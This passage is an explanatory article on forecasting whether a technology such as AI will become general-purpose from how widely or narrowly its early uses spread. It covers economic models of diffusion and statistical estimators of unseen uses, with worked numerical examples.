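# Forecasting a technology's eventual scope from the spread or clustering of its uses

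## What it means to forecast from a technology's range of uses

Some technologies spread to almost every part of an economy, while others settle into a few trades. Electricity now runs factories, hospitals, kitchens and computers. The cotton gin did only one job, though its economic effects were large. Forecasting a technology's scope from its range of uses means looking at where people have already made it work while it is young, and judging which of these it will resemble. Economists, historians and statisticians have each worked on parts of this problem, and forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy now depend on such judgments.

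### Terms

A *use* is a distinct purpose that a technology serves, such as pumping water out of a mine or correcting a computer program. A *field* is the wider area of activity that a use belongs to, such as an industry or an occupation. One field can include many uses. For example, a law firm that drafts contracts and searches old case files with the same software has two uses in one field.

The *application frontier* is the set of fields in which people have successfully used the technology so far. It widens when new fields adopt the technology and narrows when fields abandon it, for instance for a cheaper rival. *Scope* is the range of fields the technology serves once its spread has largely ended. A forecaster can observe the frontier today and wants to predict the scope.

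Three measurements are easy to confuse. *Breadth* is how many different fields use the technology at a given time. *Concentration* is how much of all use falls in the few most common uses, usually measured by the top-ten share, the percentage of activity in the ten largest uses. *Depth* is the share of people or firms within one field or task that use the technology at all. A technology can be used in many fields but by few people or firms in each. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe something close to this for AI. They report that adoption has grown rapidly among consumers and firms, although most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

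### General-purpose technologies

Economists call the extreme case of wide scope a *general-purpose technology*. Many sectors use such a technology (pervasiveness), it keeps improving (technological dynamism), and it prompts inventions in the sectors that use it (innovational complementarities). These terms come from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), which gives the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as examples.

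A *complementary invention* is the further invention or reorganisation a sector needs before a technology is useful to it. The redesign of factories for electric motors is an example. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the installed horsepower in US manufacturing at the turn of the twentieth century and over 80 percent by 1930. Cheaper power was only part of the gain. A steam-driven plant had to group its machines around belts and shafts close to the engine, whereas small electric motors let managers arrange machines to suit the flow of work.

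The line between general purpose technologies and others is not very sharp. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, point out that most technologies have each trait to some degree, so the difference is one of quantity. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey agree in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. On their account, the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but nobody can name the year it began to qualify.

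Bekar and colleagues also distinguish having many uses from being widely used. The railway has one generic use, moving things along a track, yet most of the economy relied on it. Scope here means the number of fields a technology serves, so the railway is broad, though it would be narrow by a count of uses.

Wide use alone does not make a technology general-purpose. The economic historian Alexander Field gives the example of the felt-tipped pen, which has general uses but improved only slightly on what came before. Evidence about a technology's range of uses therefore helps show whether it is pervasive, but not whether it has the other two traits. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) examined claims that blockchain, nanotechnology, 3D printing and several other technologies were general-purpose, and found that most rested on widespread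 interest and ignored the remaining criteria.

### Two readings of an early record

Suppose a forecaster has a record of a technology's uses in its first few years. On the *widening reading*, continued spread into new fields suggests that its eventual scope will be wide. On the *clustering reading*, successes concentrated in a few fields suggest that its scope will be narrow. Both readings sound like common sense, and people use both, often without saying so.

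*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), by a team from OpenAI, Columbia Business School and the Wharton School, is a recent example of the widening reading. The team classified about 8.7 million messages that workers at 973 organisations sent to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, six months after each organisation adopted it. Writing, communication and information synthesis were the most common uses, but use was also common in planning, data analysis, legal work, finance and many other areas. Chatterji and colleagues take this breadth as consistent with a general-purpose technology "for knowledge work". The qualifier matters because the same data would be just as consistent with a technology that spreads throughout office work but never far beyond it.

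History poses a problem for the clustering reading. Bekar and colleagues write that technologies that later became general-purpose typically began in a crude form, often with a narrow range of uses. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, give this as a reason to study such technologies, which look specialised at first but turn out to be fundamental. Electricity's early uses, for example, centred on street lighting and street railways. If that pattern is general, a technology as broad as electricity and one as narrow as the cotton gin would both show early clustering, and a forecaster would learn very little from seeing it.

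Early promise in many fields does not guarantee success in them. Bekar and colleagues judged that hydrogen fuel cells had many of the characteristics of a future general-purpose technology, but engineers have not made them efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt.

### When breadth and concentration disagree

The same record can support both readings. Suppose people put a technology to 10 uses in its first year, and the largest accounts for 30 percent of all activity. In the second year they put it to 20 uses, and the largest accounts for 60 percent. The number of uses has doubled, but activity is more concentrated in the largest one, so it is unclear whether the application frontier has widened.

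Those figures count uses, but the frontier consists of fields, so they cannot show whether it widened. If the ten new uses succeeded in ten new fields and no old field dropped out, the frontier widened, however uneven the activity became. If all ten are variations inside the field that already dominated, the frontier stayed where it was.

How strongly the doubling of the largest share suggests clustering depends heavily on the choice of measure. For simplicity, the table assumes that all uses except the largest are equal in size.

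| Measure | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 10 | 20 |
| Share of the largest use | 30% | 60% |
| Top-ten share | 100% | 79% |
| Effective number of uses | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Activity outside the largest use, if the total stays at 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Activity outside the largest use, if the total grows from 100 to 400 | 70 | 160 |

The top-ten share falls, since a technology with only ten uses has a top-ten share of 100 percent by definition. So two ordinary measures of concentration move in opposite directions on the same data. The effective number of uses is one divided by the sum of the squared shares: it is the number of equal-sized uses that would produce the same concentration. It drops from about seven to under three even though the plain count doubles. (The generality index, a score from 0 to 1 for how evenly later patents that cite a patent spread over technical classes,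 builds on the same sum of squares.)

The last two rows matter most for a forecaster. Activity can grow even as its share of the total falls. If total activity stayed flat, everything outside the leading use shrank from 70 units to 40, and the new uses are tiny. If total activity quadrupled, the rest more than doubled, and the technology is spreading across many uses while one grows fastest. Activity outside the leading use rose only if total activity grew by more than 75 percent. A reader given only percentages can't tell these cases apart.

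A record four times as large will include more rare uses even if people's behaviour has not changed, so some of the ten "new" uses may be *unseen uses*, which existed or were possible in year one but had not yet appeared in the data.

### What a useful signal has to do

A measure of early uses can fail as a forecasting signal by arriving too late. Patent citations are the standard example. Researchers have to wait about a decade after an invention before the number of later patents citing it means much, and Goldfarb and colleagues complain that by then managers have little use for it.

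A feature found in the early years of steam, electricity and computing may also have been present in technologies that stayed narrow in use. We don't know whether it predicts broad use until someone has checked that those technologies lacked it.

A forecast from a technology's range of uses may do no better than a guess from the *base rate*, the proportion of all technologies that turn out broad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in every 100 new technologies become broad. A forecaster who always answers "narrow" is then right 95 times in 100 without examining any of them. Now suppose a signal appears in 4 of the 5 broad technologies and in 19 of the 95 narrow ones. Only 4 of the 23 technologies with the signal are broad, so a technology that has it has a 17 percent chance of wide scope. That is more than three times the base rate, but the technology will still most likely stay narrow.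 The true base rate is disputed, because some scholars recognise two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution and others recognise many more.

Whether a signal meets these demands depends on the test. An *early test* uses only data that existed before anyone knew the technology's scope. A *test in hindsight* applies the measure afterwards, usually to technologies chosen because they are famous.

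Jovanovic and Rousseau start a technological era in the year when a technology reaches a one percent share in the median sector, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. Nobody could have calculated the 1894 date at the time, because they reached it by drawing a line between figures for about 1890 and 1900. They also applied the rule to two technologies they already knew to be important, so we don't know how many forgotten ones crossed the same threshold. These are not faults in their paper, which was meant to compare two eras, not to predict a third.

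Hindsight also affects the choice of categories. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg ask who would have thought of the carburetion of a car engine as computing. An analyst listing the possible fields for computers in 1960 would have left it out, while one making the list today includes it without noticing that this relies on later knowledge. A proper early test therefore has to fix the list of fields and the list of candidate technologies, including those that later failed, as of the same early date as the data.

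Testing such a forecast also requires an outcome to score it against. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that electricity's adoption in the United States levelled off around 1929, but information technology was still spreading when their data ended, three decades after its starting date. Goldfarb and colleagues, who built a measure from job advertisements, acknowledge that they have no ground truth to compare it with.

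### Why the answer matters for AI

Carollo and colleagues write that AI appears to have all three traits of a general-purpose technology. The economic value of those traits depends on how many kinds of work AI reaches. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimates the productivity gain from the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two quantities.

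The full formula multiplies four factors: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the portion of those where using it is profitable, the cost saving, and labour's share of the value produced. Acemoglu's inputs are 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent, which give a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 with 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent and got 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs, which differ most in the share of tasks exposed to AI. Changing only that input to 60 percent triples Acemoglu's estimate to about 2 percent.

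In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), working at the AI company Anthropic, model three scenarios to 2030. They separate the share of tasks that AI affects (20, 30 or 50 percent) from the share of instances of those tasks in which people use it (20, 40 or 60 percent). Multiplying the two shares gives AI 4 percent of all work in the modest scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* The model also builds in a forecast about scope by assuming that AI affects only cognitive tasks and leaving out rapid advances in robotics.

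Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They note that AI's effects on the labour market have so far been muted, which is equally consistent with a modest future and the very beginning of an extreme one. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's capabilities and use are growing. In the model, however, the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a forecaster who wants to distinguish them before then needs evidence other than output and employment. The obvious place to start is the record of where people already use AI.

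## Why uses spread or stay clustered: economic theory

A record of where people use a technology is hard to interpret without some account of why it moves from one field to the next. The best-known account is the model that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg published along with the term general-purpose technology. In this model, one kind of inventor supplies and improves a core technology, such as the steam engine or the computer chip, and another makes complementary inventions in the sectors that use it.

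### The feedback between core and users

When a core technology improves, complementary inventions become more valuable, so more sectors find one worth paying for. Their added demand for the core lets its supplier earn more from improving it further. Sectors can therefore benefit one another without dealing directly. Hospitals, for example, gain when banks buy more computers, because the banks' spending helps pay for the next chip.

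The feedback continues only while someone pays for the next step, and it can stop because each inventor keeps only part of the gain. Suppose that improving the core would cost the supplier 100. Four sectors already use the technology, and the improvement is worth 30 to each. Three others do not use it yet. Each would need a complementary invention that costs 30 and would be worth 25 with the present core but 60 with the improved one. If everyone invested, the gains would total 300 and the costs 190.

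Whether anyone invests depends on how the supplier and the users split the gains. If the supplier's share is below a third, it earns less than 100 even with all seven sectors on board, so it doesn't invest in the core. If its share is above a half, each newcomer keeps less than the 30 that its own invention costs, so it stays out. Both sides can profit only if the supplier's share is between a third and a half. Stronger patents for the supplier don't always help, because they reduce the users' incentive by as much as they raise the supplier's.

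Even a workable split may not be enough. With a 40 percent share, the supplier earns 48 from its four present users, 96 if two of the three newcomers join, and 120 if all three do. So it has reason to improve the core only if it expects all three to join. But the newcomers have no reason to invest until they see the better core. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the usual result "too little, too late" innovation, meaning that both the core and its applications improve less, and more slowly, than they should.

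A forecaster who found this technology stuck in four sectors would be wrong to call it narrow, because one large buyer that committed early could be enough to bring in the other three.

### Critical mass

Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, applied the idea to a whole economy. In their model, a new technology affects output only after firms have developed enough compatible components for it. As a simplified example, suppose output per unit of resources is proportional to a technology's built-in productivity multiplied by its number of components. If an old technology has 60 components and a new one has twice the built-in productivity, the new one matches the old at 30 components. At 29 it is still worse, so producers ignore it, though developers may have worked on it for years.

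In the first phase, the economy diverts resources from production into development, so output grows slowly or even falls. Growth picks up only in the second phase. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996), Helpman and Trajtenberg modeled sectors that differ from one another, with each adopting at its own time and setting off its own two-phase cycle. They used the transistor to work out why some sectors adopted early and others late.

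The evidence for the slowdown is weak. Graham and Iacopetta (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology*, point out that American research spending grew at a fairly constant pace after the Second World War while the economy went through expansions and depressions, which is not what the model implies. Bekar and colleagues' objection matters more for forecasting. They note that early models of this kind assume everyone recognises a general-purpose technology on arrival and can predict its value over its whole life. This assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out the uncertainty that forecasters face.

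Later modellers dropped the assumption that a technology's success is given in advance. In a 2003 model by van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg, a candidate technology fails if inventors develop too few supporting components. Cantner and Vannuccini (2021), in *Pervasive technologies and industrial linkages*, let technologies compete, so that success or failure is a result of the model. Korzinov and Savin (2018), in *General Purpose Technologies as an Emergent Property*, model technologies as a network and find that the likelihood of a general-purpose technology emerging depends on conditions including how knowledge spreads and how concentrated research effort is. In models like these, scope depends partly on what happens around the technology, so inspecting the technology itself at the start would not be enough to determine its scope.

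### The cost of complementary invention

The cost of complementary invention varies widely among adopters. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* reexamines data on how 86,879 American business establishments used the internet in 2000. Advanced internal systems, which take expertise to set up, were more common in large cities, where that expertise is easier to find. Email and web browsing were somewhat more common in smaller places, where firms gained more from cheap communication with the outside world. Differences in cost and benefit both shaped adoption, and they favored different places.

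A technology that works may still not spread if people can't agree on the changes needed to use it. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a system, built by Mullainathan and Obermeyer from 246,265 emergency visits, that predicted heart attacks better than hospital doctors did. They use rough payoffs of their own to work out how doctors and administrators would respond as prediction improves. For a patient with a 15 percent chance of a heart attack, both prefer to begin with a cheap stress test. At 99 percent, both prefer to go straight to cardiac catheterisation, an invasive procedure that gives a definitive answer. At 50 percent, doctors still prefer the stress test, but administrators prefer catheterisation. Better prediction can therefore create a disagreement, and a hospital may turn down a system that works because new billing rules or liability protection would be too much trouble to negotiate.

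### A threshold account

Firms and households adopt a technology when they expect its benefits to exceed its costs, according to Economics Observatory's *How do new technologies spread across the global economy*. A lower price or higher quality therefore leads more of them to adopt it. The same rule gives a threshold for adoption across a whole sector.

Suppose a sector would spend an amount M on the technology and must also pay C for its complementary invention. Let q be quality per unit of price, so that M buys Mq units of service. Each unit is worth b to the sector, over and above what its present method provides. Adoption pays when bMq is at least M + C, or

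q ≥ (1 + C/M) / b

The right-hand side is the sector's threshold. If b is 0.5 and the complementary invention costs as much as the technology itself, the threshold is 4. Halving the cost of the complementary invention lowers it to 3, with no change in the core.

Suppose there are two technologies, each with 50 sectors it might serve. For both, quality per unit of price starts at 1, doubles every five years and levels off at 128. Their first five sectors are the same, with thresholds of 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. The Narrow technology has one more sector with a threshold of 6, and its other 44 have thresholds above 200. The Broad technology has 35 more sectors with thresholds between 6 and 128, and its last ten have thresholds above 200.

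| Year | Quality per unit of price | Sectors using Narrow | Sectors using Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 20 | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| 25 | 32 | 6 | 19 |
| 30 | 64 | 6 | 29 |
| 35 | 128 | 6 | 40 |

The two records are identical for the first ten years and differ by only one sector at year 15. A forecaster who extended the trend of the first ten years in a straight line would predict 15 sectors by year 35 for both, far too many for one and far too few for the other. Early adoption shows only the lowest thresholds. To estimate the rest, the forecaster has to assume how thresholds are distributed, and the forecast then depends on that assumption.

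Clustering is evidence against wide scope only in proportion to how much the technology improves while its uses stay clustered. Between years 15 and 20, quality per unit of price doubles, and Broad gains four sectors while Narrow gains none. By year 35, Narrow has improved sixteenfold since year 15 without attracting any new adopters. That is good evidence that it will stay narrow, and much of that evidence is available well before year 35. If improvement had stopped at year 15, neither technology would have gained sectors after that, and the standstill would not have shown which one had sectors that would adopt it after a little more improvement.

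The example makes forecasting easier by assuming that quality improves on a fixed schedule. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, revenue from existing uses has to fund the improvement. Suppose Broad's sixth sector had a threshold of 10, and the first five brought in only enough money to raise quality to 8. Broad would then stop at five sectors, fewer than Narrow, and never reach the other 35 it could have served. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2021) describes the favourable case, in which early adoption by some users makes later adoption easier for a broader set.

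Adoption thresholds also change. According to Stokey's 2018 lecture, also called *Technology Diffusion*, the tractor's quality-adjusted price fell sharply early on without bringing widespread adoption. Wages were flat until 1930 and then fell slightly, and a labour-saving machine is worth less where labour is cheap. Improvements to the old method can also raise a threshold. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg notes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, just after the ships that would replace them had appeared. New machinery on board cut crews by two-thirds. A sector that looks closed to a technology may therefore adopt it later, once the old method stops improving.

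### Uses that nobody could have listed

The threshold account starts from a list of sectors, each with a known use for the technology. Rosenberg doubts that anyone can draw up the list. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio's customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies sending private messages from point to point. When others first proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of no regular use for it except Sunday sermons.

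Rosenberg gives several reasons for such failures. New technologies arrive in a primitive state, and their uses depend on later improvement. They often need other inventions that do not exist yet. People tend to think of them as supplements to existing technologies. For example, people first saw railways as feeders for canals. Many major inventions also began as solutions to one narrow problem.

The first of these reasons is consistent with the threshold account, because it concerns how fast q will rise. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against just over one pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee knew what the engine was for but got the engineering wrong.

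Radio is a harder case, because nobody could have estimated a threshold for broadcasting before thinking of broadcasting. Rosenberg suggests that "ignorance" describes this better than "uncertainty". A forecaster who is uncertain about a die roll can list the six outcomes and give each a probability, but has no such list for the eventual uses of a new technology.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued for a stronger version, in which the list cannot exist even in principle. A favourite example is the screwdriver, which can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Its other uses depend on what other objects and purposes exist, and these keep changing. Kauffman calls what can be reached in one step from existing things the "adjacent possible". Every step changes it, so the next invention makes today's list out of date.

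A technology's uses can spread through *exaptation*. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the term in 1982 for a trait that evolved for one function, or for none, and was then put to another, as feathers may have served for warmth before flight. Writers on innovation apply it to products that succeed in a purpose their designers never planned, as several heart drugs have.

Rosenberg's evidence, as he says, consists of anecdotes chosen from technologies that became very important, so it cannot show how often surprises occur.

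The argument is also stronger for uses than for fields. Nobody in 1910 could have listed the eventual uses of radio, but a government statistician could have listed the industries of the time. The question "How many of today's industries will use this technology?" therefore has a definite answer, even if nobody can say what they will use it for. Such a list omits entirely new industries but covers most of the economy. The argument does make the thresholds less reliable, because a field whose eventual use nobody has thought of looks permanently out of reach until someone thinks of it. A forecast built from known uses will therefore tend to be too low.

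### The economists' reply

Economists treat ignorance of future uses as a shortage of knowledge, which can be modelled like other shortages. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, distinguishes inventors' knowledge of their own business from their knowledge of other people's, which he calls entrepreneurial knowledge. The engineer knows how to build the device and the shopkeeper knows what is tedious about running a shop, but neither has reason to know what the other knows.

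In Bresnahan's model, an inventor goes ahead if the invention's expected value exceeds its cost. The expected value is the invention's value on its own plus k times the inventor's expected share of the value from combining it with someone else's, where k is the probability that the inventor can find a suitable partner invention. In the seven-sector example, with a 40 percent share, the supplier's expected income from improving the core is 48 + 72k, so k must be at least about 72 percent for each newcomer to justify spending the 100. If k is zero, a bigger share of the combined value has no effect, because the inventor does not know the value is there.

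Once a product is on sale, k rises, because shopkeepers can look at the device and think about their own work, and the engineer can see who buys it. In Bresnahan's model, early uses therefore earn money and also show people in other fields what is possible. The model also allows for general technologies that begin as several specific ones. Following Rosenberg's earlier work on machine tools, Bresnahan calls this technological convergence. Separate industries solve their own problems, and someone later notices that the solutions share a component and sells it to all of them. A forecaster tracking one technology as it spread outwards from a first field would miss this, because the separate industries' solutions come before the general technology.

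The economist Martin Weitzman instead treated new ideas as combinations of old ones. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so the possibilities soon exceed what anyone can examine, and the effort of searching them becomes the limit on growth. On this view, future uses can be counted but are too numerous to check. Kauffman would presumably reply that listing the pairs does not list their uses, since the same pair can serve purposes that do not exist yet.

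Bresnahan's reply explains why intelligent people failed to foresee broadcasting, without assuming that it was unforeseeable in principle. The reply is less useful for forecasting before launch, because Bresnahan accepts that the overlap between what is technically feasible and what people would want can be unknowable at that stage, when nobody has enough of the information. An invention's value to society can be calculated only later, once information from the whole economy is available.

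### What a forecaster should see early

All of these accounts are consistent with a technology that starts in a few fields and later serves many. They differ in what else they predict we would see while the technology is still limited to those few fields.

| Account | Early sign of wide scope | What looks the same for narrow technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback between core and users | Several sectors pay for improvements that also help outsiders | The number of sectors at the start |
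| Critical mass | Compatible products pile up before output responds | Flat or falling productivity |
| Thresholds | New sectors join as quality per unit of price rises | The first few sectors |
| Uses nobody can list | Users find purposes the supplier never planned | Experts' lists of likely uses |

Some of these signs are easier to read than others. The number of compatible products is visible early, but the critical number depends on how good the rival technology is and may only be clear afterwards, because the technology with 29 components and the one with 31 have nearly identical histories. Improvements that serve outsiders are a more direct clue, since a supplier that depends on one sector has good reason to tailor the core to it. Quality per unit of price can be tracked as it happens if buyers in different sectors want roughly the same thing from the technology. If banks want accuracy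 and film studios want speed, there is no single q, and progress that looks rapid to one sector may bring another no closer to its threshold.

The timing of unplanned uses can roughly distinguish the economists' explanation from Kauffman's. If people miss uses because they lack knowledge, as the economists hold, unplanned uses should be frequent after launch and become rarer as people in each field learn what the technology can do. If each new use makes others possible, as Kauffman holds, they need not become rarer. In both cases, an unplanned use shows that the earlier list of uses was incomplete, but not how many are still missing.

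## Estimating how many uses have not yet been seen: the statistics

Alexander Corbet, a British naturalist, trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species only once and another 74 only twice, and later asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species two more years of trapping would add. A forecaster faces the same problem when estimating how many new uses of a technology more records would reveal. Each use corresponds to a species, and each record of someone using the technology, such as a conversation with a chatbot, corresponds to a trapped butterfly.

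### The accumulation curve

An *accumulation curve* plots the number of distinct uses found so far against the number of records examined. It climbs steeply at first, when almost every record shows a new use, and flattens as repeats become more common. A forecaster may wrongly take this flattening to mean that people have found nearly all the uses.

That would be right if all uses were equally common. With K equally common uses, the expected number still unseen after n records is K(1 − 1/K)ⁿ, a formula that appears in *The Statistical Compass* (2026). For 80 uses and 1,000 records it gives about 0.0003, so the list would almost certainly be complete. In practice a few uses usually dominate. If ten uses make up 95 percent of all activity, 95 records in every 100 repeat one of those ten, and the curve looks nearly flat however many rare uses remain. (Small samples cause a similar problem for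 the generality index, which comes out too low for patents with few citations.)

### What the rare uses reveal

Most of the information about unseen uses is in the rarest ones. Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 records that cover 60 uses.

| Times a use appears | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 15 or more | 20 |

Statisticians write f₁ for the number of uses that appear exactly once, f₂ for the number that appear twice, and so on. Here f₁ is 20 and f₂ is 10.

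The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next record shows a new use is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of uses recorded exactly once and n is the number of records. In the example it is 20/1,000, or 2 percent. Any of the 1,000 records could have come last, and the last record would have shown a new use only if no other record showed the same use. That is true of exactly 20 records.

Herbert Robbins proved that the squared error of this estimate averages at most about 1/n, whatever the mix of species. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) compares this bound with its own. For 1,000 records, Robbins's bound limits the typical error to about 3 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself when the estimate is 2 percent. With the counts in the table, though, the standard error is only about 0.6 points.

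About 2 percent of the next records should fall outside the 60 known uses, but those records could represent five new uses or five thousand.

Anne Chao's formula gives a minimum for the total. If S is the number of uses seen so far, there are at least

S + f₁²/(2f₂)

uses in all. The example gives 60 + 400/20, so at least 80.

Suppose each use appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, with a different λ for each use. If records arrive independently, the chance that a use appears zero times is e^(−λ), once λe^(−λ), and twice (λ²/2)e^(−λ). Adding these up over all uses gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, the numbers of uses seen zero times, once and twice. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, f₁² is at most 2f₀f₂ for these expected values, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). This minimum is exact only when all uses have the same λ. Roughly speaking, many uses seen once and few seen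 twice suggest a large pool of uses, most of them unseen.

The true total can be far above the minimum. If the example had 1,000 more uses, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of appearing in any record, they would produce on average 0.1 sightings in 1,000 records. The table would very likely look the same, and the formula would still give 80 when the right answer was over 1,000.

Shakespeare's known works, for example, contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Chao's formula gives an estimate of at least 23,800 words that he knew but never used in them. In 1976, Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted also used the counts of words that appear more than twice, and estimated that the number was at least 35,000. Neither estimate has an upper limit.

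### How far ahead a sample can reach

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes two questions that people often confuse: "how much could one discover?" and "how much will we discover?" Chao's formula addresses the first. The second is usually more relevant to a forecaster with a deadline, and a formula that I. J. Good and George Toulmin published in 1956 addresses it. If the next sample is t times as large as the first, the expected number of new uses in it is

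f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − f₄t⁴ + …

For Corbet, another two years of collecting meant t = 1. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) reproduces the whole calculation, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

In the example, 500 more records (t = 0.5) should reveal about 8 new uses. Collecting 1,000 more instead (t = 1) should reveal about 14, if the 20 common uses split evenly between odd and even counts and so cancel out. The standard error of that second figure is nearly 9, so even a forecast for twice the data is rough.

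Beyond that the formula fails, because the powers of t grow without limit. For 3,000 more records (t = 3), a single use that appeared 50 times contributes minus 3⁵⁰, a number with 24 digits. The terms for common uses, which provide no information about the unseen ones, far outweigh the terms for rare uses, which do.

Efron and Thisted's method for controlling the later terms worked well in practice but came without a guarantee. Orlitsky and colleagues generalised it. They cut the sum off at a random point and average over many such points, so that most of the errors cancel. They prove that the result is reliable for t up to a limit roughly proportional to the logarithm of n, and that no method can do better in the worst case.

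The logarithm is 6.9 for 1,000 records and 13.8 for a million, so a thousand times as much data only doubles how far ahead anyone can forecast. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for a log of uses, because Orlitsky and colleagues measure error against the number of new records, each of which could in principle be a new use. An error of 10 percent over 1,000 further records is therefore 100 uses, more than the 60 that the forecaster in the example has seen.

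To forecast further ahead, a forecaster has to assume something about the uses too rare to have appeared. A common assumption is a *power law*, under which ever rarer uses keep appearing in a regular proportion. Eriksson shows that the simple formula S((1 + t)^α − 1), where α is f₁/S, then predicts the number of new uses well. In the example, α is one third.

The next table compares this with a second assumption, that only 20 uses remain unseen and all are equally rare, which fits the same data about equally well. The figures are expected totals of distinct uses.

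| Records in all | Only 20 unseen uses | Good-Toulmin | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 68 | 68 | 69 |
| 2,000 | 73 | 74 | 76 |
| 4,000 | 79 | unusable | 95 |
| 10,000 | 80 | unusable | 129 |
| 100,000 | 80 | unusable | 278 |

The forecasts agree closely until the number of records doubles, then diverge. By 100,000 records, one technology has 80 uses, while the other has 278 and is still gaining more. The first 1,000 records don't strongly favour either forecast, so a long-range forecast depends mostly on the assumption behind it.

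### Heaps' law and the record of inventions

The power-law forecast is a form of *Heaps' law*, which linguists first noticed in texts. The number of distinct words in a text grows roughly as its length raised to a power below one, so new words appear less and less often but never stop appearing. The power is about 0.45 in an example from *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018), which means that doubling the length increases the number of distinct words by about 37 percent.

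Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, found the same pattern in the words in texts, edits to Wikipedia pages, the songs people play online and the tags they attach to web content. To explain it, they turned Kauffman's adjacent possible into a model. Someone draws a ball from an urn of coloured balls and returns it with ρ extra copies. If its colour has never come up before, they also add ν + 1 balls in new colours. When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of colours seen grows as the number of draws to the power ν/ρ. With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, it takes four times as many draws to double the number of colours seen.

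Eriksson's formula implies that a fixed pool with a power-law tail produces the same curve, so a forecaster can't tell from the curve's shape whether the technology is creating new possibilities or continued sampling is revealing old ones. Tria and colleagues had a better test. They shuffled the order of events and found that related items were more tightly bunched in the real sequence than in the shuffled one, as one would expect if one novelty leads to another. The same test would work on dated records of a technology's uses, though a passing fad would also cause bunching.

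Few researchers have applied these methods to inventions, and there appears to be no published study that applies the species estimators to the uses of a single technology. The nearest large data set is American patents from 1790 to 2010. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) examines these patents through the codes, about 161,000 in all, that patent examiners use to describe what is new in each invention. Until around 1870, the number of codes in use grew as fast as the number of patents. Its growth then slowed sharply, and the accumulation curve for codes has been nearly flat since.

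Invention did not slow down when the growth in codes did. Youn and colleagues also counted distinct combinations of codes, and these kept growing at about 0.6 per patent throughout the two centuries. Inventors had most of the components early on and kept finding new ways to combine them. Judged by the codes alone, invention would have looked almost finished by 1900, but the number of combinations showed no sign of levelling off. Whether an accumulation curve flattens depends on what the analyst counts as a separate type, and the same applies to counts of a technology's uses.

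However, nobody could have drawn the flat curve in 1900, because it uses codes created later. When the Patent Office creates a new code, examiners also apply it to old patents, so a patent from 1880 can carry a code created a century later. This moves the first appearance of many codes back in time and probably exaggerates the flattening.

*NOVA* (2026) applies Good-Turing and Good-Toulmin to discoveries that an AI system generates. One result is that f₁/n estimates only an upper limit on the chance of a new valid output, because f₁/n also counts invalid outputs. The same limit applies to a log of a technology's use, since the log includes failed attempts and the application frontier includes only fields where the technology succeeds.

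### Why technologies break the assumptions

The formulas assume that the next sample comes from the same population as the last. Corbet's butterflies met this condition fairly well, since Malaya would have had much the same species two years later. Technologies meet it less well, because they improve and get cheaper, and each improvement changes what people do with them.

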